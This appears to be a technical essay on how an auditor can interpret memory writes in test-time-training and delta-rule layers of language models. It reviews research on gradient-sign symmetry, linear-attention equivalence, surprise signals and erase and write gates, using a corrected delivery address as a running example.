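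This also changes the test in which a user repeats an address. Under the delta rule, a write of zero means that the memory already returns the value. In a TTT layer with its initial gains, the write is almost zero whenever v − k points along ẑ, whatever its length, or in exactly the opposite direction. An auditor who sees almost no write therefore can't conclude that the memory returns the right value.

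### The prediction part in trained models

Training makes the gains unequal, so part of the prediction term can survive. How much survives depends on the activations as well as the gains. Hu gives two examples with ẑ = (1, −1, 1, −1). If the squared gains are (1, 2, 1, 2), the prediction term still vanishes. If they are (1, 1, 2, 2), which have the same mean and variance, the surviving part is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). An auditor therefore can't determine its size from the saved weights alone and has to measure it on running text.

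Hu did this on three released models with 24 layers each, dividing the length of the prediction part by the length of the whole gradient. The average ratio was 0.265 for TTT-Linear at 760 million parameters, 0.251 for TTT-Linear at 1.3 billion and 0.318 for TTT-MLP at 760 million. The two parts can partly cancel, so the ratio can exceed one and isn't a share of the write. The prediction part was close to zero at the start of training, but these ratios show that it is present in the finished models.

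To see whether the prediction part matters, Hu removed it from every write while the two TTT-Linear models read *War and Peace*, and scored their predictions at 100,303 token positions. Removing part of a gradient usually changes its length as well as its direction, so in a second run Hu rescaled the remainder, separately for each token and head, to the length of the full gradient at that point.

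| Model | Normal perplexity | Prediction part removed | Removed, with length matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, 760 million | 12.77 | 13.15 | 13.13 |
| TTT-Linear, 1.3 billion | 11.34 | 11.68 | 11.66 |

With lengths matched, perplexity rose by 2.8% in the smaller model and 2.9% in the larger one, so smaller writes don't fully explain the loss of quality. These increases are modest, since stopping all writes raised perplexity more than fourfold. They were small or even negative near the start of each 2,048-token window and generally larger later, as one might expect if uncorrected errors accumulate. But Hu didn't control which facts conflicted in the text, so this pattern can't show that old associations were the cause.

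The evidence comes from one book, which may have been in the training data. Removing the term also deletes the contribution of the offset β, and Hu didn't run this test on TTT-MLP. Matching the length of each token's write doesn't match the length of the chunk's total. It is still fairly secure that the term exists in trained models and that their predictions depend on it somewhat. But the models never had to replace a stated fact, such as an old address, with a new one, so whether the term helps them do this is untested.

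### How fast a delta rule overwrites

For the plain delta rule, the speed of replacement has an exact formula. Let a token write an old value several times at the same unit-length key, and then let another token write a new, perpendicular value at that key just as often. Each write moves the memory's answer u a fraction η of the way to the target, so u becomes (1 − η)u + ηv. Starting from an empty memory, r old writes give (1 − q)v_old, where q = (1 − η)ʳ. After r new writes the answer is:

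u = (1 − q)(q v_old + v_new)

Hu measures replacement by a margin m, the cosine similarity of the answer to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The common factor 1 − q drops out, because cosine similarity ignores length, which leaves:

m = (1 − q)/√(1 + q²)

A margin of 1 means complete replacement, which happens when η = 1. A margin of 0 means a tie, and an additive memory always ends in one after equal numbers of old and new writes. With η = 0.02, the delta rule has a margin of 0.014 after one old write and one new write. After fifty of each, q = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364 and the margin is about 0.60. Reaching 0.90 takes about 116 of each.

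The old and new writes also need matching keys. In a simulation with 128-dimensional keys, one old write, one new write and η = 1, Hu added random noise to the key at each write. The average margin fell from 0.999 without noise to 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 per entry, and to 0.128 at 0.20. A correction worded very differently from the original statement could have the same problem if the wording produces a different key.

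The formula can't predict when a correction will take effect in a trained model. Hu warns against using it that way because it ignores LayerNorm, offsets, chunked gradients and the way the model's representations change as it reads. Hu measured the quantity that plays the role of η, the step size times the squared length of the key, and found layer medians between about 0.001 and 0.042 in the two TTT-Linear models. If the formula applied, these values would suggest that a correction takes dozens or hundreds of writes. To find out how long a corrected address actually takes to replace the old one, someone would have to give a model corrected addresses and measure its answers.

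### Rebuilding Titans from the paper

Titans was released without code. In *Titans Revisited*, Gavriel Di Nepi, Federico Siciliano and Fabrizio Silvestri of Sapienza University of Rome report the design choices they had to make themselves. They couldn't tell from the Titans paper whether the model should predict from its last segment of text or from all of them, how it should reduce the combined output of memory and attention to the original size, or whether the main block was a shallow encoder or a layer to be stacked. The Titans paper also didn't give the number of attention heads and layers or the method for encoding positions.

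Almost none of these gaps are in the memory's update equation, but they still affect what the memory does. They help determine the inputs from which the layer makes keys and values, and the outer loop trains the key and value projections around whatever design the builders choose. Two models with the same update equation can therefore write different things to memory for the same sentence.

The rebuilt model performed respectably but did not clearly beat the models it was compared with. It filled in masked words with 5.51% accuracy, compared with 5.58% for a comparable Transformer and 5.23% for the rebuilt model without its memory. It scored 0.437 at recommending films, on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.445 for an established recommender and 0.342 for an attention-only version. A memory-only version slightly beat two standard models at forecasting temperature readings,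 but its results were worse than those in the original paper.

Di Nepi and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall against the baselines to splitting the input into segments, usually of 32 to 128 tokens, which limits how far attention reaches. The memory made up for some of this loss. In another test, they froze the Transformer and trained only the memory weights for 50 passes over the data. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and later got worse. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer suited the changing memory. This test is quite far from normal use, where the memory processes a text once, so it is weak evidence about the ordinary inner loop.

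These scores can't confirm the rule, which is the harder problem for an auditor. A memory with a somewhat different write might have scored about as well, and the weaker forecasting result could come from poor tuning or a difference in design. Without the original code, an auditor can't compare the rebuilt write with the original.

### What to inspect besides the equation

An auditor first needs the code, in the exact version that produced or runs the model. Hu lists the revision of each repository and gives an example of why option names aren't enough. In one vision model, a setting that reverses the memory's gradient leaves a convolution branch unchanged. The auditor also needs the configuration, which determines the chunk size, the optimizer, the normalization and any division by chunk length.

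Then she needs the trained constants used in the write. In TTT layers these include the gains and offsets of LayerNorm, the parameters that set the step size, and the learned starting weights. Because of those starting weights, a memory can return something for the user's key before it has read anything. She also needs to know any momentum at the start of the chunk, each token's position in the chunk and, in a design like ParaTTT, whether the model read or generated each token.

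With all of this, she can recompute the write and compare it with the change in the running model's memory. She also needs to check her own software. Hu had to convert the TTT models from one programming framework to another, and tested the converter on small artificial models with seven deliberate mapping errors. The test caught all seven. Because of rounding, she shouldn't expect the recomputed write to match the model's exactly. She can estimate how much disagreement to allow by computing the same rule in two equivalent ways, as Loo and colleagues did for Gated DeltaNet.

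The first premise, that the published update rule is the rule that runs, holds best for the delta-rule matrices in released models, where the short published formula still applies under parallel processing. In TTT layers and LaCT, the running rule is still explicit, because an auditor with the code can compute every write, but it is longer than the textbook step and affects what the memory keeps differently. For Titans, an auditor can examine a particular reconstruction but cannot check that its writes match those of the model Google tested.

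## Whether the inner loss describes storage at all

Suppose the auditor has the right code and has recomputed the write that corrected the user's address. She also finds that the write lowered the inner loss, so the memory's answer for k₂ has moved toward the new value. According to the second premise, this shows that the write's purpose was to store the new address.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that trained TTT layers don't work by storage and retrieval. They report four results that they consider incompatible with that account, and they prove that many of these memories are equivalent to a form of linear attention. Their evidence gives reason to doubt that the inner loss describes what a write is for, but much less reason to think that the layers store nothing.

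### Four results that seem odd for a memory

Liu and colleagues worked with two designs, both of which use the dot-product loss. One is LaCT, in a 760-million-parameter language model and in a smaller model for view synthesis, the task of drawing a scene from a new camera position. The other is ViTTT, an image classifier with TTT layers. Two of the four results come with scores (PSNR measures how closely a generated image matches the real one, in decibels):

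| Version | LaCT on text, perplexity (lower is better) | LaCT on views, PSNR (higher is better) | ViTTT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent in place of descent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

In one of the results without a score in the table, Liu and colleagues ran more gradient steps on the memory of finished LaCT models than had been used in training. The inner loss fell, but text prediction and image quality got steadily worse. If a lower inner loss meant better storage, and the models depended on storage, the extra steps should have helped or at least done no harm.

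Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. The slow weights had adapted to a memory that takes a fixed number of steps, and any other number produces outputs that the later layers were not trained on. This mismatch would hurt a storage system too. Titans was similarly sensitive to chunk size.

A lower dot-product loss also doesn't mean a more accurate copy, because the loss falls both when the memory's output turns toward the value and when the output gets longer. For a value of (1, 0), the output (1, 0) has a loss of −1, while (3, 4) has a loss of −3 despite being a much worse copy. LaCT's weight normalization limits how long the outputs can get, but it doesn't make the loss a measure of accuracy.

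For the gradient-ascent test, Liu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch with the memory's gradient reversed in training and in use. Each write then raised the inner loss, but the models performed about as well as before. This is the most striking of the four results and has drawn the most detailed reply.

Liu and colleagues tested how the memory is read by giving it each token's key instead of its query, and the scores hardly changed. They don't say whether they retrained the models, but the slightly better perplexity suggests that they did. They argue that the same swap would badly damage ordinary attention, because each token would match itself best and the layer would mostly return that token's own value.

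LaCT's language model avoids that problem. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the layer reads before it writes, so each token reads from a memory that holds only earlier chunks. A read with the current key returns whatever earlier tokens stored at similar keys, which is still a lookup by address. A delta-rule layer does the same kind of read at every write to compute the residual. So the result shows that the language model can do without a separate query, not that it retrieves nothing. This argument doesn't apply to ViTTT, which reads after it writes.

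Finally, Liu and colleagues compared the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model using t-SNE, which plots long vectors as points on a plane so that similar vectors tend to land close together. In every layer, the queries were visibly separate from the keys, and the memory's outputs were visibly separate from the values. They conclude that the layer queries its memory with inputs unlike those it trained the memory on, so the outputs can't be reliable retrievals.

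This is a fair worry for a nonlinear memory like LaCT's, since a network can return almost anything far from its training inputs. Distance on such a plot matters less for a matrix, because a read depends only on the dot products between the query and the stored keys. For example, if the keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the queries (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) are far from both keys, but each retrieves exactly the right value. The swap test also limits how much the mismatch can matter in LaCT. Replacing queries with keys removes the mismatch and changes the view-synthesis score by at most 0.01 decibels.

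### Storing the negative of an address

In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu shows how a model could reverse its memory's gradient without performing any worse. The simplest case is a matrix with the additive write. Gradient ascent changes the write to W ← W − ηvkᵀ, so the matrix stores −v instead of v, and every read has the opposite sign. The next part of the network multiplies the read by a learned matrix P. If training produces −P instead of P, the minus signs cancel and the layer's output is unchanged.

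Hu proves this for deeper memories as well. Let the memory be f(x) = W₁h(x), where h has weights Θ that also change during reading, and let the loss be −vᵀf(k). Compare an ascent model that starts at W₁, Θ and P with a descent model that starts at −W₁, Θ and −P:

1. The gradient for the last matrix is −v h(k)ᵀ. It doesn't contain W₁, so it is the same in both models. One model adds it and the other subtracts it, so their last matrices remain exact negatives of each other.
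2. The gradient for Θ does contain W₁, and it changes sign when W₁ does. The update direction is also reversed, so the two reversals cancel and Θ changes in the same way in both models.
3. The reads are therefore exact negatives, and P and −P make the outputs equal.

In a numerical check with a nonlinear memory and 11 inner steps, the two outputs were identical. Operations such as Muon and weight normalization preserve the symmetry if negating their input negates their output. The sign must also change only on the memory's branch. In LaCT's language model, the memory shares its values with a window-attention layer and the block adds their outputs, so negating the shared values or the shared output would also disturb the attention. In the vision model ViTTT, the reversal setting leaves one branch unchanged, so the sign would change only on the other branch.

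Liu and colleagues also explain their result by saying the learned weights absorb the sign, but they and Hu differ about what follows from this. If an ascent model and a descent model can carry out the same computation, equal scores can't show whether that computation is a memory. Hu claims only that one would expect equal scores if two separate training runs arrived at matching solutions, not that they actually would.

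The symmetry still counts against the second premise. In a model trained with ascent, storing the corrected address raises the inner loss, so an auditor who relied on the loss would think the layer was removing the address. She can't tell what a rise or fall in the loss means until she knows how the rest of the network reads the memory.

The delta rule has no such symmetry, because its gradient contains the memory's current output. Suppose we again store the two addresses, with key overlap 0.9 and write strength 0.8, but use ascent for both. The first write leaves W = −v₁k₁ᵀ. At the correction, the memory returns −0.9v₁, so the residual is v₂ + 0.9v₁, and ascent subtracts 0.8 times that. After a sign flip at the output, a query equal to k₂ returns 1.62v₁ + 0.80v₂, whereas ordinary descent gave 0.18v₁ + 0.80v₂. The reversed delta rule has strengthened the old address instead of removing most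 of it, and changing signs elsewhere in the network cannot repair that.

Hu tried both descent and ascent on a small classifier with the plain squared-error loss. In each episode, the model saw 12 labeled examples from eight classes and then had to classify a new one. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy was 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So the outer loop can work fairly well even with the wrong sign, though accuracy was about nine points lower. However, each class keeps its label throughout an episode, so the memory never has to replace one value with another, which is where the reversed delta rule should do worst.

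Hu also reversed the gradient in finished TTT-Linear models without retraining them, and in a separate test stopped their writes altogether. Here are the main tests of both kinds:

| Test | Tested by | Model | Inner loss | Retrained? | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | Liu and colleagues | LaCT, 760 million | dot product | yes | perplexity 16.43 | 16.19 |
| Reversed gradient | Hu | small classifier | squared error | yes | accuracy 79.5% | 70.4% |
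| Reversed gradient | Hu | TTT-Linear, 760 million | squared error after LayerNorm | no | perplexity 12.77 | 2,595.69 |
| Reversed gradient | Hu | TTT-Linear, 1.3 billion | squared error after LayerNorm | no | perplexity 11.34 | 1,530.27 |
| No writes | Hu | TTT-Linear, 760 million | squared error after LayerNorm | no | perplexity 12.77 | 54.18 |
| No writes | Hu | TTT-Linear, 1.3 billion | squared error after LayerNorm | no | perplexity 11.34 | 50.56 |

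The perplexity of 2,595.69 shows that a finished model depends heavily on the sign of its writes, and that writes with the wrong sign are far worse than no writes. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because their models had the chance to adapt to ascent and Hu's did not. The frozen models show that what the memory takes from the text matters a great deal in TTT-Linear, where the memory replaces attention. Neither test shows that the memory holds key-value pairs, since almost any useful recurrent state would fail the same way.

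LaCT's language models also have window attention, so they rely less on their memory. *Universal Test-Time Training* measured the memory's contribution in a related 124-million-parameter model with the same dot-product loss, a memory shared by all layers, and attention over 4,096 tokens. Stopping all memory writes raised the average loss after the first chunk by 0.008 nats, or about 0.8% in perplexity. Perplexity is a poor way to find out how a model's memory works if the model predicts text almost as well without memory writes.

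Liu and colleagues' larger model may depend more on its memory, but none of the versions they compare has its writes switched off, so there is no "no memory" score to compare with 16.43 and 16.19. They also report only one score for each version, so the difference of 0.24 may be no more than the variation between two training runs.

### The memory rewritten as linear attention

Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to any memory whose last layer is linear and has no bias term (a learned constant added to the output). Vectors are rows, and the memory is f(x) = φ(x)W, where φ(x) is the features that the earlier layers compute and W is the last layer's weight matrix. A subscript t marks the state of the memory just before the write at token t.

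1. The layer runs the memory on the key and gets φₜ(kₜ)Wₜ.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is φₜ(kₜ)ᵀ multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer.
3. Let gₜ be the gradient with respect to the answer, multiplied by −η. One gradient step then gives Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + φₜ(kₜ)ᵀgₜ.
4. Repeating this for every token so far adds up all the steps, and the layer reads the result with a query:

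oₜ = φₜ₊₁(qₜ) (W₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

Multiplying out the brackets shows that each past token contributes gᵢ to the output, weighted by the dot product of the query's features with that token's key features. This is the form of linear attention, with gᵢ in place of the value. With momentum, each gᵢ gets an extra factor to account for the later steps that repeat it. Sun and colleagues' earlier result for a linear memory is a special case.

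How much an auditor can learn from this depends on gᵢ, which Liu and colleagues call the effective value. With the dot-product loss, gᵢ is ηvᵢ, which depends only on the token and its learned step size. With squared error, it is η times the residual, so it also depends on the memory's output at that moment. In the address example, the effective values are v₁ and 0.8(v₂ − 0.9v₁). A query equal to k₂ weights them by 0.9 and 1, which gives 0.18v₁ + 0.80v₂, exactly what the delta rule returned. The new formula therefore describes the same memory, including its partial replacement of the old address.

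A further complication is that the features change when the earlier layers do. Suppose a memory with two numbers, f(x) = x·a·w, starts at a = w = 1 and reads two identical tokens with key 1 and value 1, using the dot-product loss and η = 0.5. The first token adds 0.5 to both w and a. Because a is now 1.5, the second token adds 0.75 to w. The effective value was the same both times, but the first token's update to a changed the features of the second token's key.

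The theorem still holds in this case, but the terms of its sum are no longer independent contributions from separate tokens. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changing features rule out a "simple weighted sum over history". This seriously limits attempts to divide the final state among its source tokens.

Their formula for LaCT also seems to be wrong when Muon is on. It orthogonalizes each token's contribution separately and adds the results, whereas LaCT orthogonalizes the accumulated total. If two tokens write the same pattern, orthogonalizing the total gives that pattern its standard strength, while orthogonalizing the contributions separately gives it twice that strength. However, the read is still linear in the last matrix.

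TTT-Linear doesn't fit the theorem as stated, because its memory has a bias. Treating the bias as an extra weight on a feature that always equals 1 puts the memory's raw output in the theorem's form, but the model then applies LayerNorm to that output. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, which uses a squared-error loss, but they did not test this.

### Whether linear attention is a memory

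Liu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the inner loop does not store and retrieve. They say it "parameterizes a structured mixing of queries, keys, and values". But the weights in this mixture are dot products between query features and key features, and an associative memory looks things up by computing such dot products.

Schlag and colleagues used the same mathematics for almost the opposite purpose, describing linear attention as a fast-weight memory. They also related it to a much older scheme for storing structured information, in which each outer product binds a "role" to a "filler", such as "home address" to "9 Quay Road". Liu and colleagues' title describes test-time training as secretly linear attention, and Schlag and colleagues' title describes linear Transformers as secretly fast weight programmers. Together, the two results bring us back to describing test-time training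 as a memory that a network programs as it reads. Loo and colleagues, writing after Liu and colleagues, still introduce linear recurrences as preserving the associative-memory view of attention with a fixed-size state.

The argument holds up better as a narrower claim, that fitting values to keys more closely need not make a better memory. The results for LaCT and ViTTT are good evidence for this, although many designers have assumed the opposite and added deeper networks and stronger optimizers for that reason. The later paper *DeltaTTT* (2026), which proposes a new nonlinear memory, cites Liu and colleagues for showing that a better inner fit need not improve performance, but still describes the delta rule as correcting existing associations. The summary for general readers on the conference's page for *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* is also milder than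 the paper, calling the memory picture "incomplete".

Retrieval tests are a better way to determine whether a trained model uses its memory for retrieval, and none of Liu and colleagues' three scores is a retrieval test. *GradMem* trained small LaCT and TTT-Linear models to return the value for a given key from a list of pairs. LaCT did well, though its results varied a lot between training runs, especially with many pairs. GradMem's own memory did best overall when it took more than one gradient step per write. Its loss and design differ from LaCT's, but it does retrieve better with more inner optimization. These experiments show that such layers can store and retrieve pairs when the outer loop trains them to.

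Ordinary language training seems to reward storage less. *Universal Test-Time Training* compared LaCT with a Transformer that has the same window attention but no memory, using RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 760 million parameters, the model without a memory averaged 22.3%, LaCT's published code 23.2%, and a reimplementation 26.1%. At 124 million parameters, the model without a memory scored highest, at 14.5%, compared with 8.5% for the published code and 12.7% for the reimplementation, even though both versions with a memory had a very slightly lower loss on long texts.

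The smaller models fit Liu and colleagues' account quite well, since the memory slightly improved average prediction but did not help with retrieval. The larger models seem more like they store some information and can later retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues also found that LaCT retrieved more accurately than DeltaNet with the same window attention, and that a larger memory state helped more as the text got longer. A store with limited capacity should show the second effect, though a larger state could also help in other ways.

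### How much of the inner loop the models need

Liu and colleagues also removed LaCT's components one at a time until only plain linear attention was left. Each row below keeps all the changes above it:

| Change | Text, perplexity | Views, PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| None (LaCT) | 16.43 | 25.94 |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 |
| Replace the memory's network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 |
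| Remove learned step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 |
| Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | 25.73 |

Liu and colleagues report in their introduction that the full reduction raises perplexity by 0.87, but in their results they report an increase of 0.4. The figures differ because they use different baselines. The 0.87 is measured from 15.93, the score of the version that updates only the last layer, although the introduction calls this the full TTT model. The 0.4 is rounded up from 0.37 and is measured from the unmodified LaCT, which scores 16.43. The second comparison is the right one for measuring what LaCT's whole inner loop adds to plain linear attention, and the difference is about 2.3%.

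Most of the loss comes from the last step, which removes Muon. Just before that, the memory is a single matrix with an orthogonalized additive write, and it predicts text better than the full LaCT. Zhang and colleagues instead found that a nonlinear memory beat a linear one on both text and views. Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit from the nonlinear network only on views, but they trained on different data and had already removed other components by that point, so the two results may not directly conflict.

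The model improves when the earlier layers of the memory stop changing, which is a little surprising. *Modular TTT*, which also found no benefit from deeper memories, offers a possible reason. Two memories can return the same answer for every key and still respond differently to the same gradient step. In the earlier example, f(x) = x·a·w, the memory returns its input both when a = w = 1 and when a = 2 and w = 0.5. But a small gradient step changes the product a·w in proportion to a² + w², which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The outer loop therefore has to find weights that give the right answers and also respond well to later writes. To predict what a write will do, an auditor needs the individual weights as well as the loss, the token and the memory's answers.

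The simplified versions would be easier to audit. If only the last matrix changes, a given key has the same features throughout the text. If the memory is also a single matrix with a plain additive write, each token adds its own value at its own key, whatever the memory held before. Judging by these scores, a designer could simplify the memory this way with only slightly worse perplexity. But an additive memory doesn't remove an old address when it stores a new one, and perplexity on books may not show how much that matters.

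### What a low inner loss tells an auditor

In a plain delta-rule memory, if the squared error at k₂ is zero just after the write, the memory returns exactly v₂ for that key. This follows from arithmetic, and none of Liu and colleagues' results affects it. But the auditor can't conclude from the zero error that the assistant will later send a query resembling k₂, that v₂ stands for an address, or that the memory will still return v₂ after the next thousand writes.

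A low dot-product loss is weaker evidence of storage. An auditor would have to separate the length of the memory's output from its direction, for instance by computing the cosine similarity between the output and the value. She would also have to find out which sign of that output the rest of the network is trained to use. In LaCT, she could find the sign by reversing a write in the trained model and checking what happens to the model's output. In TTT-Linear, the loss doesn't depend on the length of the memory's raw output, because of LayerNorm.

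A high inner loss is not good evidence that the memory failed, because the models trained with gradient ascent worked well even though their writes raised the loss. An auditor also can't assume that the model with the lower inner loss has the better memory, since each model's outer loop learned its own keys, values and ways of reading them.

Within one model, she can make the loss more useful by measuring it at the queries the assistant uses to fill in the delivery form. The usual loss tests the memory only at the key of the token that triggered the write. For each of the form's queries, she can compare the memory's output with the old value v₁ and the new value v₂. If the outputs move from v₁ toward v₂ after the correction, that is much more direct evidence of storage and retrieval than a low loss at k₂.

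The delta-rule matrices in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are probably a better case for the second premise than LaCT, because a low squared error means that the memory's output for a key is close to the target value, and a change of sign can't compensate for a reversed gradient. This is an inference from the formula, since Liu and colleagues tested only dot-product memories and the language models Hu tested have LayerNorm inside the loss. An obvious next experiment would be to train two Gated DeltaNet models, one that reads its memory with queries and one that uses keys, and compare them on perplexity and on retrieving corrected facts.

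## What the surprise signal and the gates measure

In a delta-rule matrix, an auditor can easily rank all the writes in a conversation by size and look for the corrected address near the top. The ranking doesn't reliably explain the writes, contrary to the third premise, which is that surprising tokens cause large ones. This is because "surprise" has a narrow technical meaning here, and learned gates rescale it before it reaches the memory.

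### Surprise in the Titans equations

Behrouz and colleagues take the idea from human memory, in which events that violate expectations are easier to remember. They call the gradient of the inner loss for the current token the momentary surprise. The running total S carries earlier gradients forward as past surprise, so the update rule, now with token positions, is:

Sₜ = μₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇L(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)
Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

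Here xₜ is the current token's vector. (The Titans paper writes M for W, η for μ and θ for η.) The layer computes three gates from each token:

- The step size η scales the token's own gradient. If η is near 0, the token adds almost nothing, however large its gradient.
- The momentum gate μ sets how much past surprise carries over. It can fall toward 0 when the context changes, or rise toward 1 when the token belongs with the ones just before it.
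- The forgetting gate α ranges from 0, where the layer keeps all of the old memory, to 1, where it clears the memory before adding S.

Momentum and forgetting both improve the model. When Behrouz and colleagues removed momentum, perplexity rose from 27.01 to 28.98 and accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing forgetting had a slightly larger effect, raising perplexity to 29.04 and lowering accuracy to 85.6%. These scores don't show whether the tokens with large gradients were the ones worth remembering.

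For a linear memory with the squared-error loss L = ‖Wk − v‖², the gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ. The size of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so:

‖∇L‖ = 2 ‖v − Wk‖ ‖k‖

Titans normalizes its keys to length 1, so in a one-layer Titans memory the size of the momentary surprise is proportional to the size of the residual. In a deeper memory, the gradients of the earlier layers also depend on the current weights, so equal residuals can produce gradients of different sizes. In a linear memory with LaCT's dot-product loss, the gradient does not depend on what the memory already holds, so an auditor cannot use it to measure surprise.

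### What a large residual means

A large residual does not necessarily mean that the token was improbable, new or important.

The inner loss and the model's uncertainty about the next token are different quantities. Suppose the user pastes a random serial number made of 36 possible characters. Nothing earlier in the text helps predict it, so the model's average prediction loss can't fall below about 5.2 bits per character. The memory's residual has no such minimum, because a layer computes the key and the value from the same token vector, say as k = Ax and v = Bx. If A is invertible, the matrix BA⁻¹ maps every possible token's key to the right value. A memory that reached this matrix would have a residual of zero throughout the serial number, even though the model could not predict its characters. Real layers normalize their keys and mix in neighboring tokens, which rules out this exact solution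 but does not make the two quantities the same.

A residual can also be large when a human reader would find nothing new. If the memory forgets 0.1% per token, about 5% of a stored address remains after 3,000 tokens. If the user then repeats the address word for word, the residual is about 95% as large as it was the first time. In a design that computes gradients by chunk, a sentence repeated within one chunk produces the same gradient both times. If the memory holds nothing relevant at the start of a text, even the word "the" leaves a large residual.

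Importance is the hardest of the three to recover. Suppose the user says "Never ship to Alder Street" and repeats it just before the assistant fills in the form. If the memory still returns the right value, the delta rule writes nothing when the instruction is repeated. The decisive sentence then ranks at the bottom of the auditor's list, even though the memory is correct.

The address correction can look minor too. Its residual is v₂ − 0.9v₁. If the two values have length 1 and are perpendicular, the residual's length is about 1.35, compared with 1 for the first address. But both values represent a home address of the same person, so they may well be similar. If their dot product is 0.9, the residual's length is only about 0.44. The size of the residual therefore depends on how the outer loop learned to encode addresses.

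### How gates and momentum change the write

The size of a write depends on the gate as well as the residual. In a delta-rule matrix with keys of length 1, it equals the gate times the residual's length. A token with a residual of length 2 and a gate of 0.01 produces a write of size 0.02, while a token with a residual of length 0.1 and a gate of 0.9 produces a write of size 0.09. The second token is a twentieth as surprising but changes the memory 4.5 times as much. An auditor who logs only the residual would rank the two writes by size in the wrong order.

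She can correct this by also logging the gate, but then part of the explanation lies in the gate, which is learned. The formula shows that the gate was 0.9 but doesn't explain why.

Momentum also spreads a write over time. Suppose μ stays at 0.9, the memory forgets nothing, and all later gradients are zero. A token that adds a change g at its own position adds 0.9g at the next position, 0.81g at the one after that, and so on, for a total of g/(1 − 0.9) = 10g. Only a tenth of this is written at the token itself, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, is written ten or more steps later. The log could therefore show a large write at a comma ten tokens after the address, even though most of that write came from the address.

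The total also depends on tokens the model hasn't read yet. If μ drops to 0 three tokens later, the address contributes g + 0.9g + 0.81g = 2.71g, about 27% of what it would otherwise have contributed. An auditor can't know the full size of a Titans write until its momentum has run out. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention have no momentum, so this problem doesn't arise in the matrices of Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3.

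In a linear memory, momentum writes the startling token's own association again, because past surprise consists of old residuals multiplied by old keys. It contains no keys or values from the tokens that follow, so those tokens are written more strongly only if their own gates or gradients are larger. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a large S as evidence that the memory stored the current token well. This doesn't fully match the explanation given by Behrouz and colleagues, who worry that gradients may become very small after a few surprising steps, so that the memory misses what comes next. They compare momentum to the way a startling moment can make a person remember the whole scene.

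### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In Gated DeltaNet, the write strength β sets both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it adds. At a β of 0.8, the layer removes 80% of the old content at the key and adds 80% of the new value. Kimi Delta Attention forgets at a different rate in each key channel (each entry of the key vector), but still has a single β for the write.

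Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replace β with two vectors. The erase gate b has one entry per key channel, and the write gate w has one per value channel. If D is the matrix after forgetting, the update is:

W ← D + (w⊙v − D(b⊙k)) kᵀ

If every entry of b and w equals β, the rule reduces to Kimi Delta Attention. In the address example, the memory returns 0.9v₁ for k₂ before the correction. With every entry of b at 1 and every entry of w at 0.5, it returns 0.5v₂ afterwards, with no trace of the old address at that key. With b at 1 and w at 0, the rule would remove the old address there and store nothing new. The single-gate rule can do that only if the new value is zero.

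This makes the log more informative but also longer. An auditor can record the removed content, D(b⊙k), separately from the added content, w⊙v. The ratio between them now varies from token to token, so she can look for tokens whose writes mostly erase. Each write to a 128 by 128 matrix takes 640 numbers to log (a key, a value and three gate vectors) instead of about 260.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the design at 1.3 billion parameters. To measure what each gate contributes, they replaced its entries with their average. In a separate control, they kept both gates but removed the subtraction of old content:

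| Version | Perplexity | Finding one of several similar items, 4,000 tokens | Real-world retrieval, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| Only the erase gate varies by channel | 16.12 | 35.2% | 29.5% |
| Only the write gate varies by channel | 16.55 | 30.6% | 28.9% |
| No subtraction of old content | 16.28 | 30.9% | 29.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the erase gate vary by channel. The last row also supports the idea behind the delta rule, since the model without subtraction predicts text fairly well but is clearly worse at separating similar items. A more informative write need not reduce performance. In a model of 31.6 billion parameters that also had full attention layers, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7% across knowledge, code, mathematics and commonsense tests, compared with 61.3% for Kimi Delta Attention.

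### What gate values leave out

An erase gate can be 1 even when the layer erases nothing. *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026) analyzes how much the memory state changes when each gate of Gated DeltaNet-2 changes slightly. The effect of an erase entry depends on the product of the key's squared entry in that channel and the squared size of what the memory holds there. If either is zero, that erase entry has no effect. The write gate scales the incoming value directly, so changing it affects the memory state even when the memory is empty.

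With a key of (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and an erase gate of (0.1, 0.1, 1, 1), b⊙k is (0.08, 0.06, 0, 0). The layer therefore removes only a tenth of what the memory returns for the key, although the average gate of 0.55 would suggest a fairly strong erasure. Such cases are likely to be common in trained layers, because they pass keys through an activation function that suppresses negative entries, which concentrates each key in a few channels.

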